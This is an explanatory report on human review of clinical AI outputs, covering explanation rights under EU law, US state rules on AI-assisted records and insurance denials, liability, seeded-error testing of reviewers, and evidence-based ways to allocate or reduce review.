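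### When a human decision weakens the right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person. If an organisation makes such a decision, Article 22 and related provisions entitle the person to safeguards, including meaningful information about the logic involved.

In medicine, a clinician usually makes the formal decision. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) points out that this human oversight, which is supposed to protect patients, may also weaken their claim to an explanation because the decision no longer counts as purely automated.

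Suppose software recommends refusing 50 patients a place in a rehabilitation programme. If the software sends the refusals itself, Article 22 probably applies. If a clinician selects all 50 and clicks "approve" without opening any of them, the hospital can argue that a person decided. The patients may then be unable to rely on Article 22, although their cases received no more consideration than if the software had sent the refusals.

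European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, which say that token human involvement doesn't count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score in deciding whether to grant a loan.

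The same reasoning might apply to a hospital whose staff nearly always follow a risk score. But credit scoring is a different setting, and a patient would first have to find out how staff used the score. The record would show a clinician's name beside the decision. To prove that the review was nominal, the patient would need evidence from the hospital, such as how long the clinician had the case open.

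Article 86 of the AI Act contains its own right to an explanation, which applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Ankolekar and Dennstädt and colleagues describe the right as applying to high-risk systems generally, but a diagnostic tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device is not on that list. A patient whose doctor followed such a tool may therefore have no claim under either provision, although the doctor's ordinary duty to explain a proposed treatment still applies.

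Even a patient who is entitled to an explanation may not get one that is independent of the AI. Ankolekar points out that a clinician who has deferred to the AI may simply pass on its conclusion.

### US state laws on records and insurance denials

Texas SB 1188, in force since September 2025, regulates clinicians directly. It allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations if they review all records created with it in a way that is consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. Practitioners must also tell patients that they are using AI.

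A doctor who signed AI-generated records unread would breach this duty, but one who read the discharge summary carefully and missed the apixaban error could have complied fully. The duty also falls on the practitioner, who may have no say over which software the hospital buys or how many summaries they must sign.

Other states have concentrated on health insurers, where reviewers can process decisions in bulk. A well-known example predates these laws. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at the US insurer Cigna that compared diagnoses with the tests and treatments the company would cover for them. When they did not match, company doctors could reject the claims in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that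 rate, the total comes to about 100 hours:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

Reviewing each claim for one minute would have taken the doctors 5,000 hours. They spent just over a second on each, which is too little time to weigh a patient's circumstances, but their signatures still satisfied a formal requirement for medical review.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said it had designed the process to speed up payment for routine, relatively inexpensive services, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. A patient could still receive an unexpected bill. The company described the technology as simple sorting, not AI, so the case mainly shows how little review a required human approval can involve.

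California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to let AI or other software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent professional must make that decision after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. This is a stronger requirement than a signature because the reviewer must examine specific evidence.

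Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on recommendations from another source. Approving denials in batches without opening the files would be hard to reconcile with that wording. But the law sets no minimum review time, so an insurer could formally comply by having the director open each file briefly. State insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans that large US employers fund themselves.

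All these insurance rules protect patients against wrongful refusals. None of them requires anyone to check whether AI has wrongly recommended a treatment, as in the apixaban error.

### Who is responsible when review fails

Professional bodies in the United States have mostly placed responsibility on the physician. The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license and discipline doctors. In its 2024 policy on AI, it holds physicians ultimately responsible for how they use AI and accountable for harm that results. It also expects them to be able to justify either following or departing from an AI recommendation. The policy is advice to the boards, which decide for themselves how to discipline doctors.

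This position is reasonable because the doctor can examine the patient and refuse to sign, and a doctor who could blame the software would have less reason to check it. But the argument is weaker if the doctor had no practical way to find the error. In the discharge case, the signature identifies only the doctor, although the software cited an outdated list, the hospital bought software that did not compare the draft with current orders, and the doctor may have had two minutes to review the draft.

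The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this problem a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can likewise take the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

Madeira and colleagues describe the same mismatch in psychiatry, where clinicians remain legally responsible while software gains influence over their decisions. A psychiatrist may fear blame for rejecting a suicide-risk score if the patient then comes to harm, and also for following a score that turns out to be wrong. In an Italian survey that Madeira and colleagues cite, most of the 254 psychiatrists said they practised defensively because they worried about liability. The survey was not about AI, but it suggests that fear of blame can change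 a doctor's decisions before anyone sues.

In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that links liability to control. Liability should give whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm a reason to do so. Under the policy, an organisation that requires doctors to use a system, and so prevents them from reducing the risk, should bear the liability. Madeira and colleagues propose a similar division, in which developers would answer for design and testing, hospitals for training, workflow and monitoring, and clinicians for judgements about the individual patient.

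European law only partly supports such a division. The AI Act imposes duties but does not compensate patients. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of negligence. It also lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof too difficult. But it does not cover a hospital's misuse of sound software, such as giving reviewers too little time. The Commission proposed a separate directive to help claimants prove fault in AI cases, then listed it for withdrawal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Patients suing a hospital over such misuse still depend on national negligence law, and the hospital's compliance with the AI Act would not settle whether its care was reasonable.

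People do not necessarily assign responsibility according to who signed. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, found that people held the hospital more responsible for an adverse event involving AI than for one involving a physician alone, and said they would be more likely to complain or take legal action. These reactions were weaker when the physician had worked interactively with the AI.

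These findings give hospitals a reason beyond patient safety to involve doctors properly. The incentive is imperfect, because patients rarely see how a review is done, and a hospital could describe a quick approval as collaboration. Participants also reported only what they thought they would do, and people who have actually been harmed may react differently. The study measured blame of the hospital, so it can't show whether doctors get more than their share of the blame. But the hospital decides how much time reviewers get and which software they use, so public blame falls partly on an organisation that could have made the review better.

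## How can a health service test its review and decide where to use it?

None of these rules requires a hospital to measure how many errors its reviewers find. The hospital will usually have some data on review, because the software logs who approved each draft, what they changed and how long they had it open. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists edits, overrides and acceptance among the evidence that human review generates. A hospital can collect these logs easily, but it can't tell from them how many errors the reviewers missed.

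### What logs can show

Suppose doctors on each of two wards approve 100 AI-drafted summaries, after editing ten of them. The drafts on the first ward contained ten errors, and the doctors fixed them all. The drafts on the second contained 40 errors, and the doctors fixed ten. Both wards have an edit rate of 10%, but the detection rate is 100% on the first and 25% on the second.

Approvals in a log are just as ambiguous, because a cursory approval looks the same as a careful one. HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises a *Lancet* viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues, who argue that review often becomes "cursory approvals" because of time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints.

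Time on screen is a little more useful. Nobody can read a discharge summary in two seconds, so a log full of two-second approvals is good evidence that doctors aren't reading. Two-minute approvals don't prove that they are reading, because a doctor may leave a draft open for five minutes while answering the phone. A doctor who has just seen the patient may also check a draft properly in only twenty seconds.

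A hospital can also use logs to decide when to investigate. If the number of edits halves in the week after a model update, the drafts may have improved, or their errors may have become harder to spot. The hospital needs a direct test to find out which.

### Testing with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known error that testers place in a draft to see whether reviewers find it. Biro and colleagues seeded errors in draft replies to patients, and a hospital can run the same kind of test with its own doctors and software.

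The testers create invented patients, have the AI draft documents from their records, and correct each draft. They then insert errors of the kinds the AI makes in practice and record how serious each would be. For a patient like the one in the fictional discharge case, the errors might include:

| Type | Seeded error | Correct repair | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated information | "Continue apixaban", although the ward team has stopped it | State that it is on hold and settle the restart date | Severe |
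| Omission | No mention of the bleed | Add the bleed | Severe |
| Fabrication | A penicillin allergy that no source mentions | Delete it | Moderate |
| Wrong attribution | Her husband's diabetes, listed as hers | Delete it | Moderate |
| Small factual error | Wrong date for a normal chest X-ray | Correct the date | Minor |

During a test, reviewers should have their usual time and access to the patient record. They should know that the hospital runs such tests, but not which drafts contain errors. If managers use the scores to discipline individuals, reviewers will have a reason to read test drafts more carefully than real ones.

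Most of the drafts should contain no seeded error, as in ordinary work, but this makes the test take longer. If 5% of drafts contain one error each, the testers need 2,000 drafts to include 100 errors. At two minutes per draft, the review takes about 67 hours. If 20% contain an error, 500 drafts and about 17 hours are enough, but such frequent errors may make reviewers more alert than they are in ordinary work.

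#### What to measure

For each draft, the testers record whether the reviewer found the error, whether they corrected it properly, whether they introduced an error into any correct text, and how long the review took.

A reviewer can find an error without repairing it. A doctor who deletes "continue apixaban" has noticed the problem, but the summary then gives the patient's general practitioner no instruction about the drug. Suppose reviewers find 60 of 100 seeded errors and correctly repair 48 of those 60. The detection rate is 60%, but 52 errors were either missed or not repaired correctly.

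Even if reviewers rarely introduce errors into correct text, they can add more errors than they remove, because drafts contain so much correct text. If 1,000 drafts of 30 statements each contain 50 errors and reviewers repair 48% of them, they remove 24. But they also read about 30,000 correct statements, and making one in 1,000 of those wrong would add about 30 errors. The new errors might be less serious, so the testers need to grade them by severity too.

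#### How precise the result is

With 100 seeded errors, the approximate 95% margin around a detection rate of 60% is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.096, or about 10 percentage points

The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 370 errors.

Results for severe errors alone are less precise. If only 20 of the 100 errors are severe and reviewers find 12, the rate is again 60%, but the margin of error is about 21 percentage points. Testers should therefore include more severe errors than occur naturally and report results separately for each level of severity.

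The formula also assumes that the results are independent, but if ten doctors review ten errors each, some will be consistently better than others. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same doctor, the margin grows from about 10 points to 13.

A hospital needs even larger samples to compare two tests. If reviewers find 60 of 100 errors before a model update and 50 of 100 after it, the margin of error on that 10-point drop is about 14 points. Review may well have got worse, but the hospital can't establish that from these tests.

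#### Keeping seeded errors away from patients

The testers should use a separate copy of the software with no connection to the live record, pharmacy, patient portal or outgoing mail. Each invented patient should have an identity number that the live system rejects, and each document should contain a hidden marker. After the test, staff can search the live system for the marker to confirm that nothing has leaked.

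A hospital could instead insert deliberate errors into real drafts and have software remove any that doctors miss. This would test doctors under real conditions, but if the software failed, a false statement would enter a patient's record. In the tonsillitis case described earlier, that happened simply because a distracted staff member saved the wrong version.

Many hospitals may have nowhere to test safely. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports on interviews with 27 US healthcare leaders in May and June 2026. Among organisations using third-party AI tools, 92% had evaluated them, but only 44% of the leaders said they had a dedicated testing platform or environment.

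Hospitals can partly test their review during ordinary work, without seeding errors. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians write their own brief version of about one note in 20 before reading the AI's draft. Comparing the two can reveal omissions that the clinician would otherwise overlook. The article also recommends checking drafts of complex visits against the clinician's memory of the conversation, because omissions matter most in those visits.

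These methods mainly test the AI. An auditor can estimate how well reviewers perform by checking signed documents against their sources. Suppose reviewers corrected nine errors in 200 drafts and the auditor finds six more. The apparent detection rate is 9 out of 15, or 60%. But auditors also miss errors. If this auditor misses 22% of them, as the annotators did in the dictation study by Zhou and colleagues, reviewers missed about 7.7 errors and their detection rate was closer to 54%.

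#### When to test again

A model update can make an old detection rate obsolete. If the previous model misspelled drug names and the new one copies outdated medication lists, doctors who learned to spot misspellings may miss the new errors. The next test should include the kinds of error that the new model makes.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends validating the whole pathway, including the clinician's response, and repeating the validation after material model updates. *High Time for Pathology AI* advises departments to assess any change to scanners, tissue staining, workflow, software or models, and to revalidate the system where necessary before switching it back on. It also recommends setting thresholds in advance for stopping the system and planning how to return to the previous version.

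Performance can change even if nobody updates the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points to changes in patients, clinical practice, devices and coding systems. Reviewers may also become less careful after months of good drafts. A hospital therefore needs to test periodically as well as after updates, although there is little evidence on how often.

### What counts as successful review

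A detection rate doesn't show whether clinicians and AI work better together than either would alone. Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight could count as successful if the pair is more accurate than the AI, or if the pair is no less accurate than the clinician working without AI. The two criteria can give opposite answers, as these invented figures show:

| Situation | AI alone | Clinician alone | Together | Better than the AI? | At least as good as the clinician? |
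|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI | 90% | 75% | 82% | No | Yes |
| Weak AI | 50% | 75% | 65% | Yes | No |
| Each corrects the other | 80% | 75% | 86% | Yes | Yes |

Studies have found both kinds of disagreement. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored higher with GPT-4 than without it, but lower than GPT-4 alone. In the later part of Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, participants did better than the failing AI but worse than people working without it.

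A hospital should compare the results of the clinician and AI working together with the results of each working alone. Beating the AI alone is easy when the AI is bad. When every recommendation in that experiment was wrong, participants needed only one correct answer to beat the AI, even though its advice was harming their performance. Matching the clinician alone is also easy when the AI is excellent. The hospital needs both comparisons because the remedies differ. If the pair does worse than the clinician alone, the hospital should improve the AI or switch it off. If the pair does worse than the AI alone, the hospital should find out which of the clinicians' changes make the results worse.

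A hospital can collect both baselines before launch through what *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls silent deployment. The AI runs on current patients' data, and the software logs its outputs without showing them to the people making decisions. The hospital can then score the AI's answers and the clinicians' decisions against the same reference standard. It should score severe errors separately, because a clinician and AI working together could be more accurate on average and still make more dangerous mistakes.

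### How rarely anyone measures review

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review published in June 2026, found 140 studies of clinicians and other health workers using AI. Only 86 compared people working with and without AI. In diagnostic interpretation, the best-studied area, 67 of 88 studies made this comparison, and 36 of those also reported how the AI performed alone. A study needs results for people alone, people with AI, and AI alone to test both of Schlicker and colleagues' criteria.

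Only 11 of the 140 studies covered documentation and administration, although these are the tasks in which clinicians most often approve a draft. Nine of the 11 included interviews, observations or other qualitative evidence, and four checked the output's quality against an external correct answer. About 86% of all 140 studies reported positive findings, but these included outcomes such as speed and user acceptance, and the review warns against treating the figure as an estimate of clinical benefit. It also concludes that researchers often discuss accountability and patient safety but rarely build them into the main evaluation.

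There is even less evidence from after launch. Only six of the 140 studies proposed ongoing monitoring and quality assurance. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources on how to monitor clinical AI. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, another third were simulations, and the only guideline contained limited advice on measures and statistics. The most common measures assessed the AI's accuracy rather than whether clinicians caught its errors.

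*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for ongoing clinician oversight. This is weak evidence, because Yesil published it on his company's website and doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how it chose the studies. Some hospitals may also have had oversight that the studies didn't describe.

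### Where to spend reviewers' time

A health service can allocate review in several ways. Under full review, a clinician checks every output before it takes effect. This gives every error a chance of being caught, but a hospital that produces 1,000 drafts a day needs 33 hours of clinicians' time a day to spend even two minutes on each.

Sampling takes much less time, but it mainly measures how well the system performs and does little to protect individual patients. If 50 of 1,000 drafts contain an error and reviewers check a random 5% of the drafts, they will see two or three of those errors on average, and the rest will take effect unseen. Sampling therefore suits outputs whose errors staff can find and reverse before they cause harm.

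Risk tiers concentrate review where errors would matter most. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests that staff might audit administrative tasks afterwards, while diagnoses, treatments and orders need stronger checks beforehand and a clear way to escalate problems. If a hospital assigns tiers by type of document, it can miss risks, because a letter to a general practitioner may look administrative but contain a treatment instruction such as "continue apixaban". The software would have to identify such instructions within each document.

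Suppose reviewers spend one minute on each of 1,000 drafts and catch 30% of the 50 errors, or 15. In the same time, they could spend five minutes on each of 200 high-risk drafts. If those drafts contain 35 of the errors and the extra time raises the detection rate to 60%, reviewers catch 21. If they contain only 20, reviewers catch 12. At a 60% detection rate, the high-risk drafts must contain more than half of all the errors for reviewers to catch more than before. Even if reviewers catch fewer errors, the change could still reduce harm if the errors they catch are the serious ones.

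#### Routing by evidence sufficiency

Software can also select cases for review by judging whether the AI has collected enough evidence for a diagnosis. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated this approach with 1,605 cases. The study used a small language model that a hospital could run on its own computers. In most cases, the model took a history, ordered tests and proposed a diagnosis.

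Before anyone accepts the diagnosis, the software hides it, along with the model's reasoning. It gives the same model only the collected evidence and asks whether this is enough to support a diagnosis. The model assigns a probability to each of five levels, from "not sufficient at all" (0) to "fully sufficient" (1). After correcting for the model's tendency to favour certain levels even when the input is blank, the software calculates an average. If the probabilities for the top three levels are 10%, 30% and 60%, the score is:

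0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.875

Clinicians check only the half of cases with the lowest scores, and the rest skip review. A hospital can use this rule only if a test on local cases first shows that the lower confidence bound for accuracy among the cases that skip review is at least 95%. If the rule fails, the software can repeat each consultation five times and check whether the results agree. If that also fails, clinicians review every case.

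The model misdiagnosed 88 of 551 cases covering seven common acute conditions. Routing sent 85 of these errors to review and let three through, so 98.9% of the accepted diagnoses were right. Selecting the same share of cases by the probability of the model's wording made only 89.8% of accepted diagnoses right. Five repeated consultations also reached 98.9%, but took about five times as much computing.

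The simulation didn't include clinicians, so it can't show how many of the 85 errors they would have caught. If they caught 30% of the errors they reviewed, about 62 of the 88 errors would get through with full review. With routing, about 63 would get through, including the three that skipped review, but reviewers would do half the work. If they used the time they saved to double their detection rate to 60%, 37 would get through with routing.

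Results were less favourable in other settings. For 599 patients with acute abdominal pain, 96.7% of the accepted diagnoses were right after a single consultation. That is above 95%, but Qiu and colleagues' formula, applied to all the accepted cases, gives a lower bound of about 94.5%, so the margin above 95% was too small. Five repeated consultations raised the accuracy to 99%. The protocol required full review for a set of cases from many specialties, where the model was right only 48% of the time, and for liver cancer records without imaging. Repeating the consultation doesn't help when the necessary evidence is missing, because the model can make the same mistake every time.

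These failures are encouraging in one respect, because the protocol required full review where the model was unreliable. But a high score doesn't mean that the diagnosis follows from the evidence, because the software hides the diagnosis when it calculates the score. The score also doesn't measure unsafe advice earlier in the consultation, which Chen and colleagues found in many runs with a correct final diagnosis. The method hasn't yet been tested with real reviewers. One of the two lead authors works for Mindray, a medical device company.

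For images, disagreement between models could be another signal. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing real time monitoring of clinical AI* describes software that compares an AI tool for detecting bleeding in the skull with five other models. A hospital could send scans for closer review when the models disagree, although models that share a weakness may all give the same wrong answer.

### The case against reviewing everything

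Some hospital leaders doubt that full review is possible. In Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, Michael Pfeffer, chief information and digital officer at Stanford Health Care, argues that keeping a human in the loop is not feasible, or even necessary, in every instance. He expects that as doctors trust AI more, they won't check every summary and citation. Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine says that people are "terrible at vigilance" and that "there are not enough humans" for human review to be the main safeguard.

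The shortage is more serious where AI does work that no clinician was available to do. In remote parts of India, health workers use algorithms to detect malaria because specialist microscopists are scarce. Requiring a specialist to confirm every result would leave many patients untested. One proposed alternative is for the state to certify the software before use, which would move much of the responsibility for oversight from the clinician to a public body.

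Review can also make good outputs worse. This happened in the heart-sound experiment when the AI was mostly right, and when physicians edited the diagnoses from Google's g-AMIE. A hospital then pays for clinicians' time and may get less accurate results.

These objections are serious, but none shows that a hospital can simply remove the reviewer. Pfeffer and Adusumalli spoke from experience on a conference panel, and neither presented data on what happens to patients when nobody checks the outputs. A lack of reviewers may also be a reason to deploy less AI. Pfeffer wants hospitals to calculate how much extra clinical work a tool will create before they introduce it.

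Where no specialist is available, the relevant comparison is with the care patients would otherwise receive. An imperfect malaria test may be much better than none. But certification before launch can't reveal a local problem that develops later, such as poor slide preparation at one clinic. A specialist elsewhere could still check a sample of slides and any that the software flags as unclear.

The evidence that people make good AI worse comes from periods when the AI was working well. In the heart-sound experiment, reviewing cost about 9 correct answers per 100 when the AI was 90% accurate, and gained 58 per 100 when it was always wrong. If an AI system were always in one of these two states, review would improve average accuracy only if the system failed completely more than about 13% of the time:

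8.55 / (8.55 + 58.33) ≈ 0.13

No hospital should tolerate such a system, and a daily sample of ten outputs would expose a complete failure almost immediately, so reviewing every output is an inefficient way to detect one. Partial failures are harder to detect. If the AI becomes unreliable only for patients with one rare condition, a small sample may include none of them. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to find such problems, because they can track results across many patients and subgroups.

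### What would justify less review

In October 2026, the American Medical Association released a nonbinding framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. It allows oversight to change with the evidence. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that AI should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance.

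*Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care* cites two precedents for treatment software that works with little supervision: Rejoyn, for symptoms of depression, and reSET-O, for opioid use disorder. A clinician prescribes these programs, and patients use them largely without clinical monitoring. Both follow a fixed protocol, so developers can test the content that patients will see. But a language model can write something new for every patient, and the article argues that open-ended conversational AI should for now remain within care that a clinician manages.

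A hospital that wants to reduce review of such a system should first show that serious errors are rare among its own patients. If auditors check *n* unreviewed outputs and find no serious errors, the upper 95% confidence limit for the serious error rate is about 3/*n*. Finding none in 300 outputs is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 10 in 1,000. To lower the limit to 1 in 1,000, auditors would need to check about 3,000 outputs and find no serious errors. They also need enough patients from each important subgroup, since a low overall error rate can hide a high rate in a small subgroup.

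The hospital also needs evidence that it would lose little by reviewing less. Finding that reviewers catch few serious errors in a seeded-error test is not a good enough reason to stop review, because they might catch more with better source links or more time. The case is stronger if review adds little even under good conditions, or if reviewers introduce as much harm as they remove. Staff must also be able to reverse an error before it hurts someone, and a named person must have the authority to restore full review if a monitoring sample crosses a threshold set in advance. Where the law requires a clinician's review, the hospital can't drop it regardless of the test results.

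The hospital could then reduce review for one kind of statement at a time, while keeping full review for a randomly chosen group of drafts as a comparison. In a discharge summary, it might start with normal test results. Doctors would still check every change to medicines, allergies and follow-up, as well as instructions such as "continue apixaban", however confident the AI was.
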